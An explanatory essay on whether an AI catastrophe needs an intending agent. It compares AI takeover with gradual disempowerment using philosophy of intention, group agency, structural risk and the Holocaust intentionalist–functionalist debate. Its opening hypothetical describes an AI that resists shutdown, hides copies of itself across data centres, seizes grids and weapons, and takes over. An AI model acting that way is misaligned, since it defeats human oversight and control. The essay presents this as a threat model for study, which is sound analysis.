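# Must an AI catastrophe have an intending agent, or can it arise from social structures?

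## What would it mean for an AI catastrophe to have an intending agent?

An AI catastrophe is a global disaster in which artificial intelligence plays a large causal part. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how it would happen. Some expect an agent behind it: an AI system that takes control from people, or a group of people who use AI to seize power. Others think that competition and a long series of small, sensible decisions could leave humanity just as powerless without anyone intending it. Historians had a similar debate for decades over whether the Holocaust carried out a purpose Hitler had long held or grew step by step out of the workings of the Nazi state. Peace researchers use the term "structural violence" for avoidable harm that social arrangements cause without any one person inflicting it.

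Suppose a company hands most of its research to an AI system that has developed an aim nobody chose during training, such as keeping its experiments running. The system works out that people might switch it off. It hides copies of itself in other companies' data centres, gains access to power grids and weapons, and waits until people could no longer stop it. It then takes over within a week. People survive, many of them comfortably, but they never make another important decision.

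Now suppose that no system hides anything. Companies replace staff with AI because it costs less, and those that refuse lose their customers. Ministries let it draft laws because it drafts them better. Armies adopt it because rival armies have. After forty years, the state lives on taxes from automated firms and has little reason to listen to its citizens. Officials who want to reverse course find that nobody remembers how to run things without AI. People live on, many comfortably, but they never again make any important decisions.

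Writers on AI risk call the seizure of power by AI an "AI takeover" and the slow loss of human power "gradual disempowerment." Both have the same outcome, so they differ only in how they reach it, and mainly in whether anyone intended it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risks are the subset that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, so an existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

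Permanence matters a good deal in that definition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, which could come with material prosperity and need not begin with an acute disaster. They add that handing decisions to machines does not by itself amount to disempowerment. People who can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement have kept the power that matters. Both stories above end in permanent disempowerment only because, by the end, nobody can do either.

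### Intending, foreseeing, risking and not knowing

To intend an outcome is to aim at it, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else. Someone who merely foresees an outcome expects it to follow from what they do but doesn't need it to happen. A poisoner who intends to kill has failed if the victim survives, and may try again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a contrasting case from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man paid to pump water into a house's cistern discovers that the water is poisoned and carries on pumping. He doesn't intend to kill the household, because his wage doesn't depend on their deaths and he loses nothing if they survive. Yet the entry points out that we would still say he poisons them intentionally. The everyday use of "intentionally" therefore covers some harms that the agent only foresaw, which causes trouble when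 people try to count intentional risks.

People can also cause a catastrophe without intending it. Suppose four company directors each release the same AI system, and in each case governments lose control of their countries. The first director wants governments to fall and releases the system for that reason. The second wants revenue and is certain that governments will fall. The third wants revenue and puts the chance at one in twenty. The fourth has never considered the possibility. Only the first is an intending agent of the catastrophe. The second foresaw it, the third risked it, and the fourth was ignorant of it. How much blame each deserves is a separate question, and the answer may not depend on intention alone.

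An agent that brings something about as a means to its goal still intends it. Discussions of AI often confuse intention with malice. Sienicki and Sienicki's central thesis is that catastrophe requires neither consciousness, nor hostility, nor an explicit intention to harm humanity. That seems right, but a system without any of these can still have aims. The system in the takeover story has no ill will towards anyone. It wants its experiments to continue, and it takes control to protect them. It therefore intends humanity's loss of control, just as a burglar who only wants the jewels intends to break the window. If people also starve because the system has diverted their electricity, it may have foreseen those deaths without intending them. Any claim about intention therefore needs to specify the outcome, because the same AI system can intend one catastrophe and merely foresee another.

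### Acts, outcomes and plans

The *Intention* entry also distinguishes three forms of intention: doing something intentionally, doing it with a further intention, and intending to do something in the future. Philosophers dispute how the three are related. In the case of a catastrophe, they correspond to performing a single act intentionally, intending the final outcome, and planning in advance.

Each can occur without the others. People can perform every act in a chain on purpose while nobody aims at the final result. Someone can aim at an outcome without having planned it, just as one can wave to a friend intentionally without first deciding to. And a plan can exist before anyone acts on it. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this "pure intending"; the entry's example is a reviewer who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. An AI system that intends to seize control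 when it gets the chance, but has done nothing about it so far, would be in the same position.

Three common remarks about disasters therefore make different claims. "Nobody planned it" means that no one designed the disaster in advance, but someone may still have seized an opportunity, as when army officers take power during a crisis they neither caused nor expected. "Nobody wanted it" is a claim about the outcome. In a bank run, every depositor withdraws money deliberately, but hardly any of them wants the bank to fail. "Nobody acted" is a much stronger claim than either, and is true almost only of natural disasters. It would be false of any AI catastrophe, since people have to build, buy and connect the systems.

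Plans complicate this further, because people can plan in detail for something other than the outcome. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe one account of the outbreak of the First World War, in which interlocking railway schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies and helped to turn largely defensive moves into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If this account is correct, planners had worked out the troop movements long beforehand, but on the whole nobody was aiming at the war that followed.

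| Case | Did anyone act on purpose? | Did anyone aim at the outcome? | Was there a plan in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system prepares for years, then seizes control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officers seize power in a crisis they did not expect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Railway schedules help bring on general war (one reading of 1914) | Yes | Largely no | Yes, for mobilisation |
| Depositors cause a bank run | Yes | No | No |
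| An asteroid strikes | No | No | No |

An AI catastrophe has an intending agent if some agent aims at that outcome. Evidence about plans or deliberate acts can mislead, because someone may want the outcome without having a master plan, and a series of deliberate acts may lead to an outcome nobody wanted.

### Who or what can have an aim?

A person is the clearest example of an intending agent. To test whether anything else is one, we can use three conditions that the philosopher List (2021) gives in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are (beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (desires or goals), and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals in light of its beliefs. List gives the example of going to the kitchen because he would like tea and believes there is some there. The conditions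 do not include having a brain or being conscious.

The conditions come from an earlier book, *Group Agency* (2011), in which List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations meet them. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their position: companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities are all agents. List appeals to explanation to argue that "the company wants higher profits" is more than shorthand for what its managers want. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational pursuers of profit, and theorists of international relations treat states in much the same way. If the best explanations of an organisation's behaviour must ascribe aims to it, we have a provisional reason to think the aims are real.

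A small example suggests why treating a group's intention as shorthand for its members' intentions can fail. Suppose a company's rule is to release an AI system if the system is safe and a rival is about to release one too. Three directors vote on each condition. Director A accepts both, B accepts only that the system is safe, and C accepts only that the rival is about to release. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the system, although two of its three directors think its own rule forbids this. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. Inferring the company's intention from the directors' individual views would give the wrong answer. Some philosophers still deny that companies have beliefs and desires of their own. This disagreement matters little for most questions about catastrophe, because where a group's leaders share its aim, there is an intending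 agent on either view.

Organisation distinguishes groups that are agents from groups that are not. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because ascribing a common aim to them explains nothing. Cooperation alone does not make a group an agent either. When workers strike or villagers maintain a well, List attributes the agency to the individuals, even if they share an intention.

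For AI systems, the most useful test of agency is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". We assume the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. The system counts as an agent if these predictions are good and take less work than predictions from physics or from the system's design. List quotes Dennett's description of such a system as "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". A volcano is not an agent by this test, because we can predict it better using geology. The stance hardly helps with a thermostat, since we can already predict what it will do from knowing what it is for. It helps much more with a chess program. Almost nobody could predict the program's next move from the state of its circuits, but anyone who knows the game and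 assumes the program is trying to win can often guess it.

Whether a machine that behaves as though it had aims has anything going on inside is a serious question for what we owe it, but matters much less for predicting what it will do. The practical sign of an aim is that the system looks for another route to its goal when one is blocked. A system that wants to stay running will therefore respond to an obstacle differently from a program that just has a fault in its shutdown routine. The stance also allows for degrees, which suits AI systems, whose behaviour may be strongly goal-directed on some tasks and haphazard on others. If thousands of copies of one system work together, we can ask whether they form a single agent, which is the same question List and Pettit ask about companies.

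Markets are a hard case, but an ordinary competitive market is not an agent, even when its effects are very regular. It can look somewhat like one, and people say things like "the market wants lower interest rates." When a government bans a drug, for example, smuggling shifts to another route. This happens because individual smugglers, each with their own beliefs and desires, find the new route. Once we know what they want and what they can earn, ascribing a further aim to the market doesn't help us predict anything new. If the sellers form a cartel with a common policy and a way of enforcing it, however, the cartel may well count as a group agent.

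### Twenty firms and a river

Consider a river with twenty factories on its banks. The law allows each to discharge 5 kilograms of a solvent a day, and each stays within the limit. The river can safely carry away 60 kilograms a day but receives 100, and the people downstream fall ill. The rule was a good one when the legislature wrote it, because there were only ten factories then.

No firm aims at the illness, and the twenty have no joint organisation that could. At the start none of them knows about the harm. Then a newspaper publishes the measurements, and all twenty carry on. Like the man at the pump, they now foresee the harm, but he pumps enough to poison the house, while no single factory's discharge would hurt anyone on its own. If one firm stops, the river still receives 95 kilograms. Eight would have to stop before the water was safe, so a firm that stops alone bears the cost without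 making the water safe. I doubt that everyday usage settles whether each firm now poisons the river "intentionally".

A structural cause, as in this example, is a set of incentives, institutions and dependencies that produces an outcome through many actors, none of whom *needs* to aim at it. A single agent may still be able to prevent the harm, as the regulator could have done by cutting the limit to 3 kilograms. There may also be an intending agent somewhere in the system. Suppose one of the firms hopes to buy the farmland downstream cheaply once the residents leave, and lobbies to keep the limit where it is. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without that firm's ambition. If the limit would have stayed at 5 kilograms anyway, through inertia and the ordinary interests of the other nineteen firms, the cause is still structural and the firm's ambition is incidental.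 If the limit would have fallen, the firm has used the structure as an instrument.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Structural thinking entered the discussion of AI risk largely through Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. At the time, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly with malicious motives, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how a technology shapes the situations in which people make decisions, and how those situations shape what people do with the technology.

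Their example of AI changing the situation is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing its weapons in a first strike and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting. Their example of the situation affecting AI is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the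 unit.

An analyst of misuse imagines changing the malicious user, and an analyst of accidents imagines a more careful engineer. In each case, changing one agent would greatly reduce the danger. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing any one agent would not have this effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

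I find the comparison more convincing for classes of events than for single ones. The Uber engineers could probably have saved that pedestrian with one change, leaving the brake on. Competitive pressure explains why a crash of this kind was likely to happen at some company. It is also awkward to treat misuse, accident and structure as rival categories, because the first two classify harms by what the last actor had in mind, while structure concerns earlier causes, and one event can involve both. A coup carried out with AI is plainly misuse, but it may also have structural causes if a race between companies put the means within the plotters' reach. The structural perspective is best read as a claim about where to look for causes, and finding structural causes does not show that a catastrophe has no intending agent.

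### How published risks are coded

The largest attempt to sort AI risks by cause and intention is the AI Risk Repository, a database kept by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. Its latest version, Version 4, appeared in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). In the accompanying paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues report 1,725 risks from 74 documents, of which they could classify 1,480 by cause. They attribute 42% of these to AI systems, 38% to humans and 20% to neither clearly, a group that includes risks arising from the interaction of the two. On intent, 35% are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and the documents did not clearly specify the other 30%.

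Although the overall split is about even, most of the risks the literature attributes to humans are intentional, while most of those it attributes to AI systems are unintentional. In the table where Slattery and colleagues cross the two codes, the cells for human-caused risks add up to about 23% of the total for intentional risks and about 9% for unintentional ones. For AI systems, about 20% of the total is unintentional and between 8% and 10% is intentional. A deliberate AI takeover belongs to this last, fairly small group.

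These figures describe what authors have written about. They don't show what is likely to happen, because the Repository does not record probability or severity, and it counts a risk ten times if ten documents each list it. A single reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes.

The definition of "intentional" matters more here. The Repository applies the label when a risk is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, so it doesn't distinguish intending a harm from foreseeing it. By this definition, the man at the pump is an intentional cause of death, and so are the twenty firms from the day the newspaper appears, although what they want has not changed. The Repository's causal classification also has no separate code for harms that many actors produce jointly. Competition between developers has its own heading in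 the other classification, by type of harm, but in the causal one it has to be coded under humans, AI systems or the residual category.

Chin's scheme comes closer, because it records separately whether a risk comes from one agent or from several interacting. It codes gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent. It codes sudden loss of control as having a single agent, an AI system, with "variable" intent. Chin's reason is that the system need not be intentional in its actions, only competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. This is odd by Dennett's test, since a system that reliably makes and carries out plans is about as clear a case of an intentional agent as a machine could offer. The remark makes sense if it means that the system has aims, but the catastrophe may or may not be among them. "Unintentional" needs the same reading in the gradual case,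 because a manager deliberately chose to replace each worker.

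## How did historians of the Holocaust argue over plan and process?

Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, nearly all of them between 1941 and 1945. The historians in this debate agreed that the killing was deliberate but disagreed about where the policy came from. Some thought that Hitler had intended for many years to kill the Jews and waited for his chance. Others thought that the regime had wanted to get rid of the Jews and turned to murder only after several other schemes had failed.

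The British historian Tim Mason named the two camps in a 1981 essay, now in print as Mason and Caplan (2010), *Intention and explanation*. "Intentionalists" explained the Holocaust by Hitler's intentions, and "functionalists" by the way the Nazi state functioned. (This functionalism is unrelated to the one in the philosophy of mind.) Mason described a quarrel that had gone on for about eleven years, half hidden in book reviews and asides, and had grown so bitter that some historians accused others of trivialising Nazism. Bessel (2003), in *Functionalists vs. Intentionalists*, recalls the May 1979 conference at Cumberland Lodge in England where the quarrel came into the open.

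### The case for a long-held purpose

Lucy Dawidowicz, in *The War Against the Jews* (1975), dated Hitler's decision to murder the Jews to 1919 at the latest, when he wrote that the ultimate goal of antisemitism must be the removal of the Jews altogether. In *Mein Kampf* he regretted that Germany had not held twelve or fifteen thousand Jews under poison gas during the First World War. Dawidowicz argued that his aim never wavered after 1919 and that he lacked only the opportunity to carry it out. Eberhard Jäckel also thought Hitler had decided before the Second World War. Klaus Hildebrand argued that the mass shootings of 1941 differed from the later gassings only in technique and were a prelude to them.

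The intentionalist view is attractive because it fits the outline of events. Hitler said for twenty years that he wanted to be rid of the Jews, he acquired almost unlimited power, and his state murdered them. Functionalists replied that "removal" can mean expulsion as well as death, and that the regime pursued expulsion for years. It drove hundreds of thousands of Jews to emigrate and did not ban emigration until October 1941. A government that already meant to kill every Jew had little reason to push so many out of its reach.

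Dawidowicz answered that Hitler hid his purpose and that Nazi leaders habitually spoke of it in veiled language. That may be true, but it makes her thesis hard to test, because evidence against a plan can then be read as evidence of how well Hitler concealed it.

### The case for a crooked path

The functionalists took their favourite image from the title of Karl Schleunes's book *The Twisted Road to Auschwitz* (1970). Martin Broszat stated the position most sharply in a 1977 essay, later published in an English collection as Broszat (1985), *Hitler and the Genesis of the 'Final Solution'*. He was replying to David Irving, a British writer whom an English court later found to be a Holocaust denier. Irving claimed that Hitler had neither ordered nor wanted the murder of the Jews. Broszat refuted that claim, but he also doubted that Hitler had ever given one general order for the murder. He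 thought the killing began "bit by bit", partly as a way out of a blind alley into which the Nazis had led themselves.

Broszat took part of his evidence from Hermann Göring, Joachim von Ribbentrop and Hans Frank, who had all dealt often with Hitler and were questioned after the war. None of them could tell of a specific order to kill the Jews. The rest of his evidence came from how officials behaved. In October 1941 the German governor of Lodz, a Polish city with a large ghetto, argued with Himmler over the arrival of 20,000 more Jews, because he had nowhere to put them. Broszat found this hard to explain if the authorities had already agreed to kill the deportees.

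The missing order is weak evidence against a plan, as Broszat explained. Murder was still a crime under German law, so a signed order would have embarrassed the courts and ministries whose help the regime needed. Hitler had signed such a paper once, reluctantly, for the killing of disabled people in 1939. The quarrel in Lodz is stronger evidence, but it concerns what officials knew, and Hitler and Himmler could have kept a plan to themselves. In September Himmler had written to the regional party chief that the Jews sent to Lodz would go further east in the spring. Broszat allowed that this letter may have been a feint, and he offered his reading as the more plausible one without claiming to prove it.

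### From threats to expulsion, 1939–1940

On 30 January 1939 Hitler told the German parliament that if Jewish financiers plunged the nations into another world war, the result would be the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe. Jäckel read this as an announcement, while Hans Mommsen (1997), in the interview *Prof. Hans Mommsen*, read it as pressure on Western governments, which German negotiators were then trying to make pay for Jewish emigration. Close to the threat, Hitler also remarked that the world had room enough for a Jewish state. Mommsen added that Hitler had said almost the same thing in 1932 and that hardly anyone took it seriously.

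The two readings are partly compatible. A threat meant to extract money can also show followers what their leader will expect of them in a war. Browning (2004), in *The Origins of the Final Solution*, thinks the more astute followers understood the threat this way.

War began in September 1939, and the conquest of Poland put far more Jews under German rule than had emigrated since 1933. Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, the Nazi organisation that controlled the police and the camps, proposed sending Polish Jews to a reservation around Lublin, in the east of the conquered territory. Hitler approved, but by March 1940 he had lost faith in the scheme. Göring, who directed the war economy, opposed Himmler's plans for moving populations. So did Frank, who ruled the "General Government", the part of Poland that Germany had occupied but not annexed.

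After the defeat of France in June 1940, the German Foreign Office drew up a plan to ship Europe's Jews to Madagascar, then a French colony. Reinhard Heydrich, Himmler's chief of security police, immediately took it over. Germany never got the peace treaty or the open sea route that the plan required.

Some intentionalists regard the Madagascar plan as a cover for a decision that Hitler had already made, but an internal note is evidence against this. In February 1942 Franz Rademacher, the Foreign Office's expert on Jews, told a colleague that Madagascar was no longer needed for the "Final Solution" because Hitler had decided to send the Jews east instead. Rademacher had no outsider to deceive, so the note shows that the diplomats had taken the plan seriously, although it can't show what Hitler thought of it. Expulsion was not harmless, either. Even Mommsen, who insists that no programme of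 annihilation existed before the second year of the war, grants that the reservation schemes had a lethal side.

### The killings and decisions of 1941

Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Hitler spoke at least four times of a war of destruction against "Jewish Bolshevism". German planners expected millions of Soviet citizens to die by execution, hunger and expulsion. Mobile SS squads, the Einsatzgruppen, followed the army and shot Jews, at first mainly men. By late summer they were killing whole communities.

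Helmut Krausnick, an intentionalist, concluded that Hitler must have given a secret oral order by March 1941. Alfred Streim objected that this conclusion rested on a story squad leaders told at their trials, where a prior order from the top would reduce their guilt. Functionalists accept that Hitler was behind the squads' massacres, and Broszat traces the first large ones to his personal directive. But they deny that the fate of Jews in Berlin or Paris was settled at the same moment.

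Browning has good evidence for treating the two separately. In August 1941, when the shootings in the east were well under way, Heydrich and the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels both pressed Hitler to start deporting the Jews of Germany. Hitler refused and told them to wait until the campaign was over.

On 16 July of the same summer, Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS officer in Poznan, in western Poland, wrote to Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations in Heydrich's office. Höppner reported on local discussions about the Jews of the Warthegau, a region Germany had annexed. He wrote that there might not be enough food for all of them in the coming winter, so it might be most humane to use "a quick-acting agent" to kill those who couldn't work. He admitted that the ideas sounded "somewhat fantastic", but he thought them feasible. No reply survives. On 3 September he wrote again, this time about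 deportations after the war, and asked whether the aim was to let the deportees live in some fashion or to eradicate them.

Höppner's letter is a central document for functionalists. A middle-ranking officer proposed mass murder as the remedy for a food shortage, and seven weeks later he still did not know his government's policy. An intentionalist can reply that we can learn little about Hitler from Höppner's ignorance. The initiative in Poznan was local, but Höppner felt safe writing such a letter and had reason to think that his superiors would not be shocked. In August a senior propaganda official told a meeting in Berlin that it would be best to kill the city's Jews who were not working.

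In mid-September Hitler changed his mind about deportation, shortly after several people had asked for it again for different reasons. The minister for the occupied east, Alfred Rosenberg, wanted revenge for Stalin's deportation of ethnic Germans. The embassy in Paris wanted to empty its internment camps. The party chief of Hamburg wanted Jewish homes for people left homeless by British bombing.

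Browning doubts that these requests persuaded Hitler, since Goebbels and Heydrich had more influence and had failed to persuade him a month before. He points instead to the war, in which German armies had just cut off Leningrad and were encircling Kiev. On 18 September Himmler announced that 60,000 Jews would go to Lodz for the winter. By 25 October the regime had banned emigration, chosen sites for the first extermination camps and tested methods of gassing. Browning holds that by then the Nazi leadership had decided to kill every Jew within its reach.

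The gas vans at Chelmno, the first extermination camp, had been running for six weeks when the Wannsee conference, which many people take for the moment of decision, met in Berlin on 20 January 1942. Heydrich spoke to senior civil servants and SS officers of eleven million Jews, from Ireland to the Urals. He said that those who could work would build roads in the east until most had died, and that the survivors would be "treated accordingly". He needed the ministries' cooperation, and a large part of the discussion concerned people with one Jewish parent and Jews married to Germans. He had expected objections, but Frank's deputy asked him to begin with the General Government.

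Historians have proposed very different dates for the decision to murder Europe's Jews. Philippe Burrin, a Swiss historian, and Browning place it within months of each other but attribute it to opposite moods in Hitler.

| Historian | Date of the decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Dawidowicz | By 1919 | Hitler's convictions |
| Jäckel | Before 1939 | Hitler's convictions, with a war in view |
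| Krausnick | By March 1941 | Plans to invade the Soviet Union |
| Burrin | About late August 1941 | Frustration as the advance slowed |
| Browning | July to October 1941, in stages | Elation at victories |
| Broszat | No single decision | Failure of the deportation plans |
| Mommsen | Perhaps as late as April 1942 | Success of local killing operations |

The dispute between Burrin and Browning suggests that the sources reveal little about Hitler's state of mind. Mommsen admits that few others accept his date, and he thinks the exact month matters more to specialists than to the general argument.

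### Cumulative radicalisation

Functionalists had to explain how a government could come to commit genocide without having planned it. Mommsen proposed "cumulative radicalisation", an escalation in which each step, often begun by rival officials, makes a more extreme one likely.

From the start, Nazi leaders agreed that the Jews must be removed, but Hitler seldom said how or where they should be sent. When Frank complained to Hitler in 1942 that Himmler was taking Jewish workers out of the arms factories, Hitler told Frank to settle the matter with Himmler.

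Officials also had no regular forum for settling anything. The cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938, and competing Nazi chiefs each cited some remark by Hitler to support what they wanted. Business, the army or the civil service could block the party's radicals in most fields, but hardly anyone with power protected the Jews. Mommsen thinks the radicals' frustrated energy therefore went into persecuting Jews. When persecutors broke the law, Hitler shielded them from punishment. Officials therefore risked little by going too far and had nothing to gain by holding back.

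Under these conditions, local officials tried out their own methods, and officials in Berlin adopted the ones that worked. Mommsen gives the example of Odilo Globocnik, the SS commander in Lublin, who began killing operations on his own initiative. The central offices then joined in and sent Eichmann to study his methods.

The last element is what Mommsen calls the "self-induced production of emergency situations". Officials created a crisis by their own measures, and then treated it as a reason for harsher ones. The Warthegau, Höppner's region, shows how this worked:

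1. From late 1939 the SS brought in ethnic Germans from the Baltic and elsewhere, and expelled Poles and Jews to make room for them.
2. Frank resisted taking more people into the General Government. The Jews of the region stayed behind, many of them in the Lodz ghetto, where the Germans gave them too little food and disease spread.
3. Höppner and his colleagues treated the hunger as an emergency and discussed killing those who couldn't work.
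4. Hitler's decision of September 1941 sent thousands more Jews into the same ghetto, over the protests of the local governor.
5. An SS squad that had earlier gassed psychiatric patients set up the camp at Chelmno. Broszat believes that its main purpose was to make room in Lodz for the new arrivals.
6. In May 1942 the region's party chief, Arthur Greiser, told Himmler that the killing of about 100,000 Jews would be complete in two or three months.

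At each stage it had become harder to go back to earlier options. Settlers were living in the expelled families' houses, and authorities in the places meant to receive those families refused to take them. By 1944 the killing had a momentum of its own. Mommsen notes that when Himmler tried to stop it late that year, Eichmann carried on.

Mommsen's account explains why the persecution accelerated better than it explains why it led to genocide. Government departments compete in many countries without committing mass murder. Mommsen accepts that Hitler's hatred underlay the escalation, but he argues that ideology can't be the whole explanation, because Nazi antisemitism differed little in content from that of the late nineteenth century, which had not produced a genocide. His argument is sound but incomplete, because those ideas had never before had a dictator behind them. It is difficult to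 say how much of the change was due to the structure of the state and how much to Hitler.

### Working towards the Führer

The most influential attempt to join the two explanations drew on a routine speech given in February 1934 by Werner Willikens, an official in the food ministry. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he meant to achieve, so everyone had a duty "to work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". He added that people who did this well would one day find that their work had become law, and that anyone who got it wrong would soon notice.

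Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, took this as a description of how the whole regime operated. Hitler was an idle head of government who disliked reading files, often appeared only shortly before lunch, and believed that many problems would solve themselves. But his broad aims were well known, and people could advance themselves by guessing what he would want and doing it first. He asked his party chiefs in the annexed Polish lands only that they be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Greiser and his rival Albert Forster, then competed to be first.

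Kershaw's account also covers people who cared little about the ideology. A shopkeeper who cast doubt on a competitor's "Aryan" descent may only have wanted the rival's customers. Doctors, lawyers and generals pursued careers and old professional ambitions. All of them helped the regime towards its goals. They could do this because Hitler, whom Kershaw calls an "enabler", had removed the barriers to inhumanity and would usually approve the result. When colleagues suggested asking Hitler about a proposal to kill 35,000 Poles with tuberculosis, Greiser thought it unnecessary because Hitler had already told him to deal with the Jews as he saw fit.

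Browning is usually described as a moderate functionalist. He finds a series of "final solutions" rather than an early plan, with emigration first, then expulsion, and finally murder. He gives Hitler a far more active part than Broszat or Mommsen did. In his account, Hitler would make a vague exhortation or prophecy, Himmler would turn it into a proposal, and Hitler would approve or delay it. No important change of policy between September 1939 and October 1941 went ahead without Hitler.

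Saul Friedländer reached a middle position from the intentionalist side. In *Nazi Germany and the Jews* (1997) he described Hitler's outlook as "redemptive antisemitism", a belief that Germany could be saved only by freeing itself from the Jews. Moderate intentionalists such as Friedländer see this belief as the main cause of the Holocaust but, unlike Dawidowicz, date the decision to kill to the years after Hitler came to power. Friedländer and Browning differ largely in emphasis.

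By 1997 Mommsen himself thought that the conflict between intentionalists and functionalists was vanishing. Bessel judged in 2003 that most serious historians of the regime had become both to some extent, if the words still meant anything. Archives that opened after the collapse of the Soviet bloc had helped. Researchers could use them to follow the killing region by region, and they found both local initiative and direction from Berlin.

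Bessel's verdict is more than twenty years old, but it still describes the broad position fairly well. Some scholars still defend the older reading. A 2022 book by John Michalczyk, Michael Bryant and Susan Michalczyk, for example, argues that the premises of *Mein Kampf* already led to genocide.

The moral dispute has outlasted the factual one. In 1976 Karl Dietrich Bracher accused historians who looked for processes of avoiding the question of guilt, and so playing down what the Nazis had done. Mason complained that the intentionalists condemned without explaining. Bessel sees the same disagreement in the 1990s disputes over Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, and thinks it was the real issue from the start.

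### What functionalists never claimed

Bracher's charge is unfair, because functionalists did not deny that people meant to kill the Jews. The men who fired the guns and ran the gas vans intended their victims to die, and so did the officials who sent the victims to them. Broszat writes that his account "does not free Hitler of responsibility".

On 30 November 1941 Himmler telephoned Heydrich from Hitler's headquarters and noted "no liquidation" about a transport of Jews from Berlin. Irving took this for a general ban by Hitler on killing Jews. Broszat replied that the note concerned one train. If Hitler did ask for an exception, he must have known what usually happened. In July 1942, when the army wanted both the trains and the Jewish workers, Himmler went to see Hitler. His liaison officer telephoned the transport ministry the same day, and within a week a train was taking five thousand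 people from Warsaw to the Treblinka camp every day.

Functionalism therefore supports the claim that there was no early plan, but not the claim that there was no intention. The regime aimed from the beginning at a Germany without Jews, and in 1941 or soon afterwards it chose murder as the means. An agent who chooses a means late intends it as fully as one who has had it in mind for twenty years. The Holocaust had intending agents whichever school is right about its origins, so it is not an example of a structural catastrophe without them.

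### How far the comparison with AI can go

This history is useful as an analogy for AI mainly because it suggests that a series of decisions can lead to an outcome nobody planned at the start, and that an intention can form along the way. Investigators who look only for an early plan may miss that later intention.

Subordinates could also guess at a superior's goals in companies and AI systems. Employees whose chief executive says only that the company must win have to work out what that permits, and if the boldest guess earns a promotion, the next will probably be bolder. An AI agent given a loosely worded task is in a similar position if its training rewarded it for anticipating what people want. In both cases, the person at the top can benefit from actions they never explicitly ordered. Kershaw's work suggests asking what happens to those who go too far in their guesses. In Nazi Germany,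 such people usually faced no consequences.

Both also involve steps that are hard to reverse. A ministry that has dismissed the staff who understood its work can't easily return to the old arrangement, and that difficulty may look like a reason to automate more.

Other features of the Holocaust do not carry over to AI. The Nazis hated the people they killed and murdered them deliberately. A firm that buys software to cut its costs does nothing comparable, and the analogy doesn't imply that people who build or use AI are like the perpetrators. The victims of the Holocaust also had no say in the policy, whereas many of the people who would lose influence to AI are making the decisions themselves or can vote on them. They may slow the process to protect their own interests.

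The greatest difference between the Holocaust and competition among AI companies or states is that the competition has no one in Hitler's position. He was there to approve what officials did, and their rivalry had a common direction because they all knew roughly what he wanted. Anyone who thinks that AI competition could still lead to disaster for humanity has to explain what would give it direction instead, perhaps profit or military advantage, and show that this would be enough. Studying the Holocaust can't settle that question. Colonial societies that destroyed whole peoples without a state policy of doing so, if there were any, would be a closer test.

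## Can social arrangements kill without anyone intending it?

The people who carried out the Holocaust meant their victims to die. Many more people have died early because they were poor, and usually nobody wanted them dead. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, one of the founders of peace research, thought these deaths could count as violence too.

### Violence without an attacker

Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, started from the idea that peace is the absence of violence. If violence means only one person deliberately injuring or killing another, a country can count as peaceful while its poor starve. To rule this out, Galtung proposed defining violence as whatever causes the gap between what people could attain, in body and mind, and what they do attain.

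By Galtung's definition, whether a harm counts as violence depends on whether the knowledge and resources of the time could have prevented it. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was hardly violence, because it may have been unavoidable, but the same death today is violence because medicine could have prevented it. Similarly, a life expectancy of thirty was not a sign of violence in the Stone Age but would be one now. A new cure can therefore increase the amount of violence in the world without making anyone sicker, if only some people can get it.

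The definition works best for bodily harm, since people largely agree that it is better to be alive and healthy. For harm to the mind, Galtung relied on consensus, which he admitted was unsatisfactory. A needlessly low literacy rate would count as violence because almost everyone values literacy, but a low rate of Christian belief would not.

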